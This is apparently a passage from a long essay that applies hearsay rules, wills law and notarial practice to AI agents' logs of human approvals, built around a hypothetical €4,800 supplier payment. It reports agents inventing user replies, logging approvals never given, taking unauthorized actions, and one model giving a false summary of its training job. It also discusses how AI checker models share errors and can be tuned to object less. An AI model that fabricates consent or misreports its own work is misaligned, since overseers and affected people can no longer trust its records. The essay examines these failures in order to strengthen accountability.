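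The false statements were rare, but agents acted on them. In two sets of follow-up runs that began from summaries containing them, agents took an unauthorized action in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, agents did so in 7 of 120. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48. In 18 of the 42 cases that Chu traced, someone had approved the action and then withdrawn the approval, as if Ruiz had said yes at 14:02 and no at 14:05.

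## The business records rule and the railway engineer's statement

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, judges exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, unless an exception applies. One exception covers business records, and its conditions are reasons to trust a log entry when its writer isn't there to answer questions.

The drafting committee's notes, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), attribute the distrust of hearsay to possible faults in a witness's perception, memory or description of an event. Some writers add insincerity. AI agents have failed in comparable ways. For example, the coding agent mistook its own words for Dwyer's, and Gemini gave a false summary of its training job. At a trial, witnesses take an oath, appear in person and face cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer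 questions them. The committee cared most about cross-examination, although it called the idea that questioning exposes errors a "belief, or perhaps hope".

The committee did not want to limit courts to witnesses who met all three conditions. It reasoned that much evidence from outside the courtroom is better than much testimony inside it, and that refusing all second-hand evidence would be folly when the alternative is no evidence. It kept the traditional ban on hearsay, with exceptions, but acknowledged the complaint that this scheme is bulky and poorly separates good hearsay from bad.

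### Ruiz's "yes" and the line that reports it

If Ruiz says "Yes, pay it", those words are not hearsay. They give permission and don't assert anything that could be true or false. Lawyers call such words verbal acts, because their legal effect comes from someone saying them. A colleague who overheard Ruiz could testify, and the other side could cross-examine the colleague about what Ruiz said and how clearly.

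The Norden line asserts that the verbal act took place. If a bookkeeper had written it and the company offered it in court to prove that Ruiz approved, it would be hearsay. A company with such a line on file has somebody's statement that Ruiz approved, but it may believe it has the approval itself.

### The conditions for a business record

Under the old common law, a business that wanted to use its books in court had to produce everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information, or explain their absence. By the 1930s this was often impossible. The U.S. Supreme Court later cited a criminal case in which a judge had kept out a bank's books because no specific bookkeeper could identify the entries. The bank employed 18 bookkeepers, who made the entries by machine. Congress relaxed the requirement in 1936. The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces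 Rule 803(6), which now sets the conditions for admitting business records.

Someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event. The Norden line seems to meet this requirement, since an agent can log an approval within a second. The "14:02" is fairly good evidence of when the agent wrote the line if the harness stamped it from its own clock, but if the model typed it as part of its text, it needs to be checked like the model's other claims.

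The information must also come from someone with knowledge. Ruiz knows whether Ruiz approved, so the line qualifies if the agent was passing on Ruiz's answer, but the parties dispute whether Ruiz gave one. The judge has to settle such preliminary questions by deciding whether the fact is more likely than not. That test now rests on a Supreme Court decision, and Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a proposal to write it into the rules. A careful judge would probably look for evidence outside the agent's log, such as a record from the approval screen that the request reached Ruiz.

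The business must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The company pays invoices every week and the agent logs every payment, so these conditions favor admitting the line. But regularity is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent's records than for a clerk's. The drafting committee credited the reliability of business records to systematic checking, habits of precision, the business's own reliance on its records and the duty to get them right. A clerk who enters the wrong amount hears about it when the supplier complains. When an agent pays a genuine invoice and wrongly records that Ruiz approved it, nobody complains, so years without complaints are weak evidence that the approval column is accurate.

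A custodian of the records, or another qualified witness, must vouch for all this in person or in a written certificate. The witness must know how the business makes and keeps its records, but need not have seen the entry being made. The head of accounts could be that witness for a paper ledger. An IT manager could explain where the agent's log is stored and who can edit it, but might struggle to explain what leads the model to write "approved".

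A record that passes these tests is still inadmissible under the rule if the source of its information or the way it was prepared suggests that it isn't trustworthy. Under the current wording of *Rule 803*, the party opposing the record has to show this. If the company offered the Norden line against Ruiz, Ruiz would have to give reasons to doubt it, such as the published cases of agents inventing user messages or the agent's ability to edit its own log. The UK payment regulation is more favorable to the person who denies an approval, because it puts the burden of proof on the payment provider.

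Ruiz could also use the absence of a record. Rule 803(7) allows a party to prove that something did not happen by showing that it is missing from a regularly kept record that would normally include it. If the approval screen logs every request it displays, and the log has no Norden request around 14:02, that gap is evidence that nobody asked Ruiz.

### The engineer's statement

After an accident at a Massachusetts railroad crossing on the night of December 25, 1940, a man named Hoffman sued for his own injuries and his wife's death. The jury had to decide whether the train crew had rung the bell, blown the whistle and kept the headlight on. Two days after the accident, the engineer who drove the train gave a signed statement about it to an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a state official, but he died before the trial.

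The railroad's trustees offered the statement as a business record and said they could prove the railroad took such statements regularly. The trial judge excluded it, and the jury awarded Hoffman about $34,000 in total. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court agreed that the statement was inadmissible.

Several facts favored admitting the statement. The engineer had first-hand knowledge and made it promptly, in the presence of a public official, and the railroad said it followed a regular practice. But Justice Douglas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a railroad's business is running trains. Payrolls, accounts payable and bills of lading help it do that, while the value of accident reports lies "in litigating, not in railroading." If regularity were enough, any company could routinely record its own version of every accident and use those records in court, where nobody could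 cross-examine them.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court that had heard the case earlier, put more weight on motive. In *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), it held that the maker of a business record must have no "peculiarly powerful motive to misrepresent", and it described the engineer's statement as "dripping" with such motives. It also relied on an older case about a streetcar conductor who had reported an accident because company rules required it. The court in that case had contrasted his report with "a simple matter of bookkeeping" done with no thought of a lawsuit.

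Judge Clark dissented, writing that hardly a grocer's account book could survive a test of motive. His objection was reasonable, because grocers write their own accounts and benefit from the debts they record. The committee that later drafted the modern rules shared some of his concern. It noted that courts had not traditionally excluded records for being self-serving, and it chose to let judges exclude a record when the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

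By the Supreme Court's reasoning, the Norden line is a fairly ordinary business record. It belongs to accounts payable, and the Court also counted entries that provide internal controls, as an approval log does, as typical of a business. But this depends on when the agent wrote the line. A line written at 14:02, before anyone had complained, resembles the ledger. If Ruiz denies the approval in November and the company then has the agent write an account of what happened, that account resembles the engineer's statement, even if it contains the same words. A log that the company keeps mainly to protect itself in disputes would fall somewhere in between.

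Motive is harder to apply to an AI agent. The engineer presumably feared blame, but an agent has no job to lose. Someone relying on the agent's record doesn't have to decide whether an AI system can have motives, only which outcomes its errors tend to favor. Most of the replies that coding agents invented allowed them to carry on or to stop work early. Grocers' customers can at least compare the account with their own memory when the bill arrives, but Ruiz receives nothing comparable when the agent records an approval.

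### Information from outside the business

In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court held that a police report on a road accident was inadmissible because it included what bystanders had told the officer. The officer had a duty to report accurately, but the bystanders had no duty to tell him anything, and his care in recording their statements could not make them reliable. Most other courts followed the decision, and the drafters of Rule 803(6) adopted the principle that whoever supplies the information must also be acting in the regular course of the business.

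Ruiz meets this condition as an employee whose job is to approve payments. A problem arises when the agent hears of the approval from someone else. Norden's sales office might write in an email that Ruiz had agreed to the invoice by phone, and the agent might then log "approved by M. Ruiz". The log would accurately reflect the email, but Norden is in the position of a bystander and also has an interest in being paid. The log entry would not show that the information came from Norden. Some courts accept an outsider's information when the business has checked it, as when a hotel clerk compares a guest's registration card with an identity document. The company could check Norden's claim by having someone ask Ruiz.

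Rule 805, on hearsay within hearsay, covers longer chains. A court may admit a report of a report only if every link qualifies separately. If a purchasing agent tells a payment agent that Ruiz approved, and the payment agent logs it, Ruiz's "yes" needs no hearsay exception because it is a verbal act. If the agents were human clerks, the first clerk's report and the second clerk's log entry would each need an exception. Even an excellent final log would not make up for an earlier report that failed to qualify. This is consistent with the experiment on relayed claims, where agents approved actions by relying on notes that had lost their warnings.

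A chain can be weak even when each link passes its own test. If four links are each 60% likely to be sound, each is more likely sound than not. But if they fail independently, the chance that all four are sound is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

### Who offers the record, and against whom

Whether a record counts as hearsay depends partly on who wants to use it. Teaching notes from Indiana University give the example of a landlord's record of damage to a flat. The record is not hearsay if the tenant offers it against the landlord, but the landlord must satisfy the conditions for a business record to offer it against the tenant. Similarly, a bank could use the company's log against the company without proving that the log is reliable, while the company would have to satisfy those conditions to use the log against the bank.

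The drafters explained this difference by the adversarial nature of litigation, in which a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. They required no guarantee of trustworthiness for statements used against the party that made them, so a bank's right to hold the company to its log does not show that the log is accurate.

Rule 801(d)(2) also covers statements by a party's human agents and employees about their work. Another set of notes from Indiana University describes a maintenance man who empties trash bins and mentions seeing toxic waste thrown away improperly. His remark can be used against his employer even though the employer never authorized him to speak for it. An AI agent is not an employee, and it is unclear whether a court would treat it as one for this purpose. The company would still find it hard to disown the log, since the drafters regarded a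 party's own books and records as usable against it.

The same rule contains the closest thing in evidence law to a direct answer on relayed consent. A party can use a human agent's statement against the person he supposedly represented only if someone shows that the agent did represent that person. The judge must consider the statement itself, but it "does not by itself establish the declarant's authority". Without that limit, anyone could become a company's representative by claiming to be one. The drafters adopted the limit for alleged conspirators in 1997 and extended it to human agents at the same time. They told judges to consider also who was speaking, in what context, and whether other evidence supported the claim.

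If the Norden agent tells the bank that Ruiz has authorized it to pay €4,800, a bank following this reasoning would give the claim some weight but also look for other evidence, such as a mandate signed by the company. Similarly, under the general law on acting for others, an outsider may rely on the appearance of authority only if the principal (the person or company represented) did something to create it, and the human agent's own assurances don't count.

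A statement is more believable when it harms the person who makes it. Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The exception applies only when the speaker can't testify. If Ruiz had written "I approved the Norden payment without reading it" and then died, the company might be able to use the message, because it could make Ruiz liable for the loss. In the Norden line, by contrast, "approved" suits the company and lets the agent finish. A log entry reading "paid without approval, Ruiz did not answer" would be more believable. The exception doesn't literally fit an AI agent, which has no money to lose and can't be sued, but the same reasoning applies as long as the agent's mistakes tend to be recording approval that wasn't given.

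Ruiz's own earlier statements may soon be usable in court as proof of the approval. Suppose Ruiz testifies as an ordinary witness and denies the approval, but once told a colleague "I approved Norden". Under the older rule, the jury can use that remark only to doubt Ruiz's testimony. The remark could prove the approval only if Ruiz had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recorded that an amendment removing this restriction was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, pending final approvals.

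### A statement that no person made

So far we have treated the Norden line like something a bookkeeper might write. But Rule 801 defines a statement as "a person's" assertion, and only if the person intended it as one. A thermometer reading is therefore not hearsay, and by the same logic neither is a line that an AI agent wrote.

A federal appeals court drew this distinction in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case about where border agents had arrested a man. The evidence included a satellite image with a marker labeled with map coordinates. The court reasoned that the label was not hearsay because the Google Earth program had generated it and the marker from coordinates that someone entered. The label would have been hearsay if a person had placed the marker and typed the label. This distinction has an odd result for approval records. The company must satisfy the business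 records rule if a clerk types "approved by M. Ruiz", but the hearsay rule may not apply at all if the agent invents the same words with no human involvement.

Furman, the judge who chairs the advisory committee, gives a practical reason why the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. People can question an AI agent, unlike a thermometer, but its answers may add little. Dwyer's agent, for example, insisted that he had written the message the agent itself had invented.

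That leaves authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The standard is low, as the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to do this by certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which an expert can certify by comparing the digests of the copy and the original.

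For the Norden line, a certificate about the copy would show that the file in court matches the file on the company's server. A certificate about the system might show that the log preserves whatever the agent writes to it. Both certificates could be correct even if Ruiz was at lunch and gave no approval. The drafters of Rule 902(13) foresaw the general problem and noted that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

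Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, examined this gap in "Machine Testimony", a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. She argued that some machine output resembles testimony, because its value depends on whether the machine is a credible source, and that the output can be misleading because of the machine's design, its programming or the way it expresses a result. Cross-examination is a poor remedy for these faults. She recommended other safeguards, including standards for design and operation, access to the machine before trial, the right to challenge its output by showing inconsistencies with its other output, and in some cases a requirement for corroboration. Applied to Norden, her approach would let Ruiz's lawyer run the agent on test invoices and count how often it logs approvals that nobody gave.

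American rule-makers have tried to fill part of the gap. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in May 2025 the advisory committee voted eight to one to publish a proposed Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting. The rule would have required a party offering machine-made conclusions without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. Some critics feared that this would encourage parties to do without experts, but Roth replies in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this."

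After six months of mixed public comment, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases would accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* noted that the committee had scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project to write AI rules.

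Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would probably not apply to the Norden line. The rule covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, and whether Ruiz pressed a button is an ordinary fact. It might apply to a classifier's conclusion that something Ruiz wrote about invoices amounted to consent. The committee's draft note is still useful to anyone relying on a system's records, because it suggests asking what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can audit or reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. A good test of an approval log would measure the error rate needed to apply Bayes' rule.

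A second draft rule, 901(c), might suit an invented approval better, although the committee wrote it to deal with deepfakes. It would cover any item, including text, that generative AI had fabricated in whole or in part. Ruiz would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the company would then have to prove that the conversation was more likely authentic than not. The company could object that the transcript is a genuine copy of everything that passed through the agent, including the invented message, and it is unclear how the draft rule would apply in that case. The committee is holding the rule in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

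### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs whether or not anyone goes to court. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must be useful for identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, and other articles require companies to keep them for at least six months. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty would begin to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like those used in hiring and credit.

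An agent that pays a small company's suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act. Article 12 also contains little about approvals, except that logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must name the people who verified a match. For these systems, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a way for outsiders to check the names without trusting whoever keeps the log.

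### Admissibility and belief

A bank employee deciding whether to release €4,800 could reasonably doubt that hearsay rules matter to the decision. The rules determine what a jury may hear, but jurors decide how much of it to believe, and they could reject the Norden line even after a judge admitted it. A dispute over a payment in euros may also never reach an American jury, and courts in continental Europe generally weigh such records without a ban on hearsay.

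The objection is correct about the legal effect of the rules, but the reasons behind them are also reasons for believing or doubting a record. In England, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 replaced the ban on hearsay in civil cases with a list of things for judges to consider when deciding how much weight a hearsay statement deserves. They include whether the original speaker made the statement at the time of the event, whether it passed through several people, whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent, and whether the party using it could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness.

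Lawyers developed these considerations from experience with clerks, doctors and railway workers, and some of them fit AI agents poorly. Promptness matters for people because they forget. An agent that invents a "yes" may log it within the same second, so a prompt entry doesn't protect against the fault that Dwyer and Young described. The length of the chain and the direction of likely errors apply much better to agents. The availability of the original speaker does too, because Ruiz works for the company and the bank can call Ruiz before it releases the money.

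## Wills signed by someone else before two witnesses

A bank that doubts the Norden line can telephone Ruiz, but a court that doubts a will can't ask the testator, the person who made it, because a will takes effect only at death. The dispute may come decades after the signing. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, reports in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that forgery is not unusual and that the forger is most often a relative, friend or carer. English law also lets another person sign for the testator, so courts have had to decide what proves that the testator wanted this.

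### The conditions for a valid will

Section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837* sets four conditions, and a will that fails any of them is invalid:

1. The will is in writing, and either the testator signs it or someone else signs it in the testator's presence and "by his direction".
2. It appears that the testator intended the signature to give effect to the will.
3. The testator makes the signature, or acknowledges it, in front of at least two witnesses who are present at the same time.
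4. Each witness attests and signs the will, or acknowledges their own earlier signature, in the testator's presence. The other witness need not be there for this step.

Witnesses don't have to read the will or even know that it is one, because they vouch only for the signature. The Act prescribes no wording for this. The academic article *Testing Times for Attestation* examines what "attests" requires.

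Courts have applied the third condition literally. In a 1969 case, a man named Groffman asked two friends to witness his will during an evening at a friend's house, and they signed one after the other in a separate room. The judge was satisfied that the will expressed Groffman's wishes but held it invalid because the friends had not been present together. Under section 21 of the Act, a later alteration also has no effect unless the testator executes it like a will, so adding a zero would not be enough to change €480 to €4,800.

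Section 15 voids any gift a will makes to a witness or a witness's spouse, but the rest of the will stands and the witness may still testify. Before the mid-eighteenth century, courts refused to hear interested witnesses, meaning those who would gain if the will were upheld, and this could invalidate the whole will. Voiding the gift lets the court hear the witness and removes one reason for the witness to lie.

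Under this rule, people sometimes lost their inheritance by being too careful. In a 1968 case, two daughters lost theirs because they had added their signatures to their father's will after two independent witnesses had already signed. Parliament responded with the *Wills Act 1968*, which requires courts to disregard a beneficiary's signature if the will has enough witnesses who are not beneficiaries.

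### Martin Lavin's last afternoon

Martin Lavin died in Hammersmith Hospital, London, on January 11, 2004. His niece Hanora Bem had written out a will for him that day, leaving everything to her mother, Lavin's sister Anne Liston. Someone signed it "Martin Lavin" about three hours before he died, and two staff nurses signed as witnesses. Anne died that November, after collecting much of the estate, and other relatives later challenged the will.

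At the first trial, in 2009, one of the nurses testified that Anne had not held Lavin's hand while he signed. A handwriting expert thought the possibility that Lavin had written the signature could be "realistically disregarded", and the judge, Geoffrey Vos, rejected the will. Within three weeks, Hanora and both nurses made new statements that someone had steadied Lavin's shaking hand. The second nurse, who had not testified before, was "100% certain" that the pen had been in his hand.

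The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, but the new account, that Lavin's hand had been guided, didn't fit the signature either. Guided signatures usually slope upward and show false starts. This one was fluent, although Lavin had been propped up in bed with a tube draining his chest. Vos (2011), in *Barrett v Bem & Ors*, concluded that Anne had taken the pen and signed the will herself. He believed the nurses' evidence that Lavin had tried to sign and failed, but not their account of what happened next. One nurse had become friendly with the family and wanted to help, and the other had left the room feeling she had done something professionally wrong. He also found that Hanora had concealed an earlier will, from 2002, that favored other relatives.

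Neither nurse stood to inherit anything, so section 15 would not have applied to them, but both were still wrong about the fact they were there to witness. The handwriting revealed their mistake. A log can't be checked this way, because "approved by M. Ruiz" looks the same whoever or whatever typed it.

### What counted as a direction

Vos nevertheless upheld the will. Lavin had asked to make it, approved its contents, tried to sign it and then let Anne take the pen. Vos treated this conduct as Lavin's direction to Anne to sign for him.

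The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Barrett v Bem* (2012). Lord Justice Lewison held that a direction requires a "positive and discernible communication" from the testator that he wants the other person to sign. A gesture can be enough, but merely letting the other person sign is not. Something must also show the witnesses that the testator is adopting the signature as his own. No one had testified that Lavin asked Anne to sign, or that she asked him whether she should.

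Lavin had been alert and able to speak, so the court counted his silence against the will. The court also refused to assume that he would have chosen Anne to sign if anyone had asked him, because she was the sole beneficiary. Tringham reports in *Willing & able?* that the 2002 will took effect instead.

The relatives also argued that a beneficiary who signs for the testator should lose the gift, just as a witness would. Their lawyer told Vos that signing was the more dangerous of the two roles. Vos replied that section 15 mentions only witnesses and that he could not extend it, though he accepted that a court should be especially suspicious of such a will. The Court of Appeal didn't have to decide the point, but it called it plainly undesirable for beneficiaries to execute a will in their own favor "in any capacity" and suggested that Parliament consider changing the law.

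### Strict compliance and harmless errors

"Classification of Gratuitous Transfers", a 1941 *Yale Law Journal* article by Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson, gives the standard account of what such formalities are for. The ritual purpose is to ensure that the testator meant to do something final and wasn't just talking. The evidentiary purpose is to leave reliable proof for the court. The protective purpose is to guard the testator against fraud and pressure at the moment of signing. Gulliver and Tilson doubted that the protective purpose still justified much formality, because most people no longer made their wills on their deathbeds, though Lavin did.

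John Langbein, an American legal historian, added a fourth purpose in 1975, which he called channeling. If all wills look alike, courts can recognize and process them easily. But he thought courts had lost sight of what the formalities were for. He argued that when a will has a defect, its supporters should be able to show that it served those purposes anyway. Groffman's will is a good example, since nobody doubted that he had signed it or that he meant it.

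The Court of Appeal answered in *Barrett v Bem* that questions about a will arise only when the testator is dead. That is a powerful reason to insist on every condition, because he can't disown a forged will. It is also a reason against strictness, because he can't sign a defective will again. Strictness is also supposed to spare families long disputes over what the testator wanted, but Lavin's relatives went through two trials and two appeals under the strict rule.

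Langbein had better evidence by 1987, when he reviewed a decade of decisions from South Australia, where a statute let judges excuse defects. The judges still treated writing as indispensable and were reluctant to excuse a missing signature, but they readily excused mistakes involving witnesses. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt in whole or in part, took up the idea in section 2-503. It lets a court uphold a defective document if clear and convincing evidence shows that the dead person intended it as a will. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

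The Code is also less strict about who may witness a will, and under section 2-505 a gift to a witness is valid. According to the drafters' comment, the old rule mostly hurt innocent families with homemade wills, while people who pressured a testator were careful to find witnesses with nothing to gain. A court can still investigate a large gift to a witness as a suspicious circumstance. Since 2008, section 2-502 has also let a testator acknowledge the will before a notary, an official who checks the signer's identity, instead of using witnesses.

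A bank deciding whether to pay Norden has less reason to excuse defects than a probate court. Ruiz is alive, so rejecting a defective approval means only a phone call and perhaps a day's delay. Once the money has gone and Ruiz has left the company or forgotten the invoice, Langbein's approach is fairer, and the company should be able to prove the approval by other means, such as an email from Ruiz's own account. But the South Australian judges could overlook missing witnesses because they usually still had the testator's signature. The Norden line has no witness and nothing written by Ruiz, so excusing the defect would mean relying on the agent's word alone.

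### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission wants to close the gap that *Barrett v Bem* exposed. Its draft bill would void any gift to someone who signs for the testator, or to that person's spouse, civil partner or cohabitant. It would also void gifts to a witness's cohabitant. A court could save any of these gifts if that were just and reasonable, given how the person had behaved when the will was made or proved.

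The Commission also proposes letting courts excuse formal defects, as courts in Australia, New Zealand and parts of Canada can. The court would have to be satisfied that a document or recording showed the dead person's clear and genuine wishes, and that these hadn't changed by the time of death. Under these proposals, Vos might have excused the missing direction in Lavin's case, because he was convinced that Lavin wanted the 2004 will. But if the court treated Anne as having signed on Lavin's behalf, her gift would have been void unless the court chose to save it.

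Electronic wills would be valid if the people making them used a "reliable system". According to *Modernising wills*, a summary by the law firm Withers, the system would have to link the testator and the witnesses to their signatures at the time of signing, distinguish the authentic will from copies, and protect it from unauthorized changes. The Commission decided against compulsory registration because other methods, including the kind of cryptography behind digital signatures, could keep an authoritative version secure. Witnesses could attend by video, which English law previously allowed only for wills made between January 31, 2020 and January 31, 2024.

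None of this is law yet. Under an agreement with the Commission, the government should have responded in full within a year, by May 2026. In June, the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that the government would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reports that by late November she was promising a formal response "as soon as possible" and spoke favourably of electronic wills, provided they came with safeguards.

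### When the agent holds the pen

If someone may write a dying man's name for him, an agent may in principle write "approved by M. Ruiz". But the agent, like Anne, has a stake in the signature, because it needs the signature to finish the job, or at least tends to err toward recording one. Someone without a stake should therefore witness Ruiz telling the agent to write it.

The test in *Barrett v Bem* would settle several of the cases in which coding agents went ahead without an answer. A timer that runs out while Ruiz is at lunch isn't a positive communication, and neither is a default option that nobody changed. Ruiz could want Norden paid, approve the supplier and start to open the request, and still have done no more than Lavin did. A classifier that infers consent from friendly remarks about invoices uses the same reasoning as Vos, whom the Court of Appeal overruled.

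The court's advice on drafting is useful too. As Lesley King explains in the *Law Gazette*, when someone signs for a testator, the witnesses' clause should state this. It should also record that someone read the will over to the testator and that he appeared to understand it. A log entry on the same model might read:

> Payment of €4,800 to Norden Supplies, invoice 2217. Entered by the payment agent at the direction of M. Ruiz. K. Lind saw M. Ruiz read the invoice and tell the agent to pay it, 14:02

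This entry, unlike the original, shows that Ruiz didn't write it. Lind also has to do more than a witness under the Wills Act, who can ignore the will's contents. A will's text is on the paper that the testator signs, whereas an agent could show Ruiz one invoice and pay another. Lind would have to add the last sentence personally, through an account that the agent can't use, because an agent that can invent Ruiz's answer can also invent a witness.

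Deciding who has no stake is harder. Norden's sales office clearly has one. Lind, a colleague from another department, would satisfy an internal auditor, but a bank in a dispute with the company might think Lind was on the company's side. The nurses are a reminder that loyalty and embarrassment can distort testimony even when no money is at stake. They also testified years after the event. A statement Lind writes at 14:02 is better evidence than one Lind gives after Ruiz and the company have fallen out.

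The obvious objection to requiring a live witness is the time it takes. A testator may go through the ceremony once or twice in a lifetime, but a company may pay dozens of invoices a week, and a colleague who has to watch every approval will soon stop watching. A live witness makes sense for a first payment to a new bank account or an unusually large sum. For other payments, a company might consider using a second AI model, which costs little to run and doesn't become less careful with repetition.

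### A second AI model as the witness

In 1949 an English court held that a blind man could not witness a will, because he could not see the testator sign. A second model usually has a similar problem. It reads what the harness sends it, which is normally the same conversation the first model read. If the first model wrote a "Yes, go ahead" for Ruiz in that conversation, the second model can confirm that the transcript contains those words, but not that Ruiz said them.

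Builders could fix this by sending the second model a direct signal from Ruiz's approval screen, but ordinary software could then compare that signal with the payment order more predictably. A model would be more useful if Ruiz answered in free text and the checker had to judge what the words covered.

Another difficulty is that models learn from much of the same text, so they may misread a conversation in the same way, for example by taking an instruction for a user's message because it sounds like one. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, so the figure can't be carried over to approvals, but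 it is a reason not to assume that a second model's mistakes are independent of the first's.

The effect could be large. Suppose each of two models wrongly reports an approval in 1% of the cases where Ruiz gave none. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one such case in 10,000. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong in one in 200, fifty times as often.

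The company that runs the payment agent would probably also choose the second model, write its instructions and store its answers. It could change the instructions until the model objected less, or ask again after a refusal and keep only the yes. Section 15 covers the witness's spouse as well as the witness, and the Law Commission would add cohabitants, because people who share a household tend to share its gains. Two models run by the same company are at least as closely connected. A bank could reasonably give more weight to a model that it ran itself, using data taken directly from the approval screen.

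Even that model would make a poor witness in a later dispute. Lawyers questioned one of the nurses at both trials, and the change in her account helped persuade Vos that she was unreliable. But the second model may have been retired by then, and if it is still running, it will have no information about 14:02 beyond the disputed record. A second model is more useful as an alarm. If it reports no approval from Ruiz, the bank has a reason to call before paying, and a false alarm does little harm.

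Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, two "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match made by a remote identification system, so a model cannot serve as either one. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The two people work separately because each has to judge whether the faces match, and one might sway the other. Witnesses to a will watch together because they have to vouch for the same event. An approval record mainly needs the kind of check that witnesses provide, since the dispute is over whether Ruiz said yes. The AI Act also asks for little proof that the two checks took place. Its preamble allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator, and it suggests that it could be enough for the system to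 record their confirmations automatically in its own logs.

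## Notaries and the foreclosure affidavits of 2010

A bank that has never heard of K. Lind has little reason to believe Lind's statement that Ruiz approved a payment. Notaries public act as witnesses for strangers. American states commission them to identify people who sign documents and to certify that those people signed. Notaries can fail in this role, even though they seem to be a good answer to the problem of loyal or interested witnesses. In 2010, bank employees admitted that they had signed thousands of sworn statements without swearing to them, and notaries had certified the statements anyway.

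### What a notary certifies

The rules vary from state to state, but the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model law, is a good guide. It requires the signer to appear before the notary in person. The notary must either know the signer from earlier dealings or identify them, usually from a passport or driver's license. A credible witness can swear to the signer's identity instead, but the notary must know that witness or see the witness's own passport or license, so one witness can't vouch for another.

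In an acknowledgment, the signer declares that the signature is theirs and that they signed for the purpose stated in the document, though they may have signed it earlier, somewhere else. In a verification, the signer swears that the document's contents are true, which makes it a sworn statement, such as an affidavit. Ruiz could acknowledge a signed order to pay Norden €4,800, and the order would be the approval itself. If Ruiz instead swore in November to having approved the payment in October, that would be testimony about an approval, and it could be false.

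In both cases the notary has to establish only the signer's identity and that the signature is theirs. The notary doesn't investigate whether the document's contents are true. If Ruiz signs for the company, Ruiz also declares that the company authorized the signing, but the notary doesn't check that either.

A notary who signs a certificate vouches for having followed the rules on identity, appearance and conflicts of interest, but not for the signer's willingness, though people often assume otherwise. The model law lets a notary refuse to act if not satisfied that the signer is competent and signs "knowingly and voluntarily", but the drafters' comment explains that the notary has no duty to find out. The certificate is therefore modest evidence that Ruiz signed willingly, since an outsider met Ruiz and saw no reason to refuse, but it is no evidence that Ruiz read or understood the invoice.

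An AI agent could not take anyone's place at this meeting, because the model law requires both the person who appears and the notary to be an "individual", meaning a human being. Someone who is physically unable to sign may direct a person other than the notary to sign for them. The notary must then write on the document who signed and at whose direction. Putting such a note on Martin Lavin's will would have required somebody to ask whether he had directed his sister to sign.

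A notary may not act on a document if the notary or the notary's spouse is a party to it or would benefit directly from it. A court can set aside a notarial act that breaks this rule. But under the drafters' comment, a company may employ its own notary and even make the notary's salary depend on notarizing company documents. The reason is that the benefit comes from the job, not from any particular document. A notary on the payroll of Ruiz's company could therefore certify Ruiz's signature on the Norden order.

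The model law also has an optional section requiring notaries to keep a journal. Each entry gives the date and time, the type of document, the signer's name and address, and how the notary identified the signer. A paper journal must be a bound book with numbered pages, so that a missing page is noticeable, and the notary must keep it for ten years after the last entry. A certificate with no matching entry is evidence that the meeting never happened. The drafters suggest that states could also make the signer sign the journal, as California did, which would give a later reader a sample of Ruiz's handwriting.

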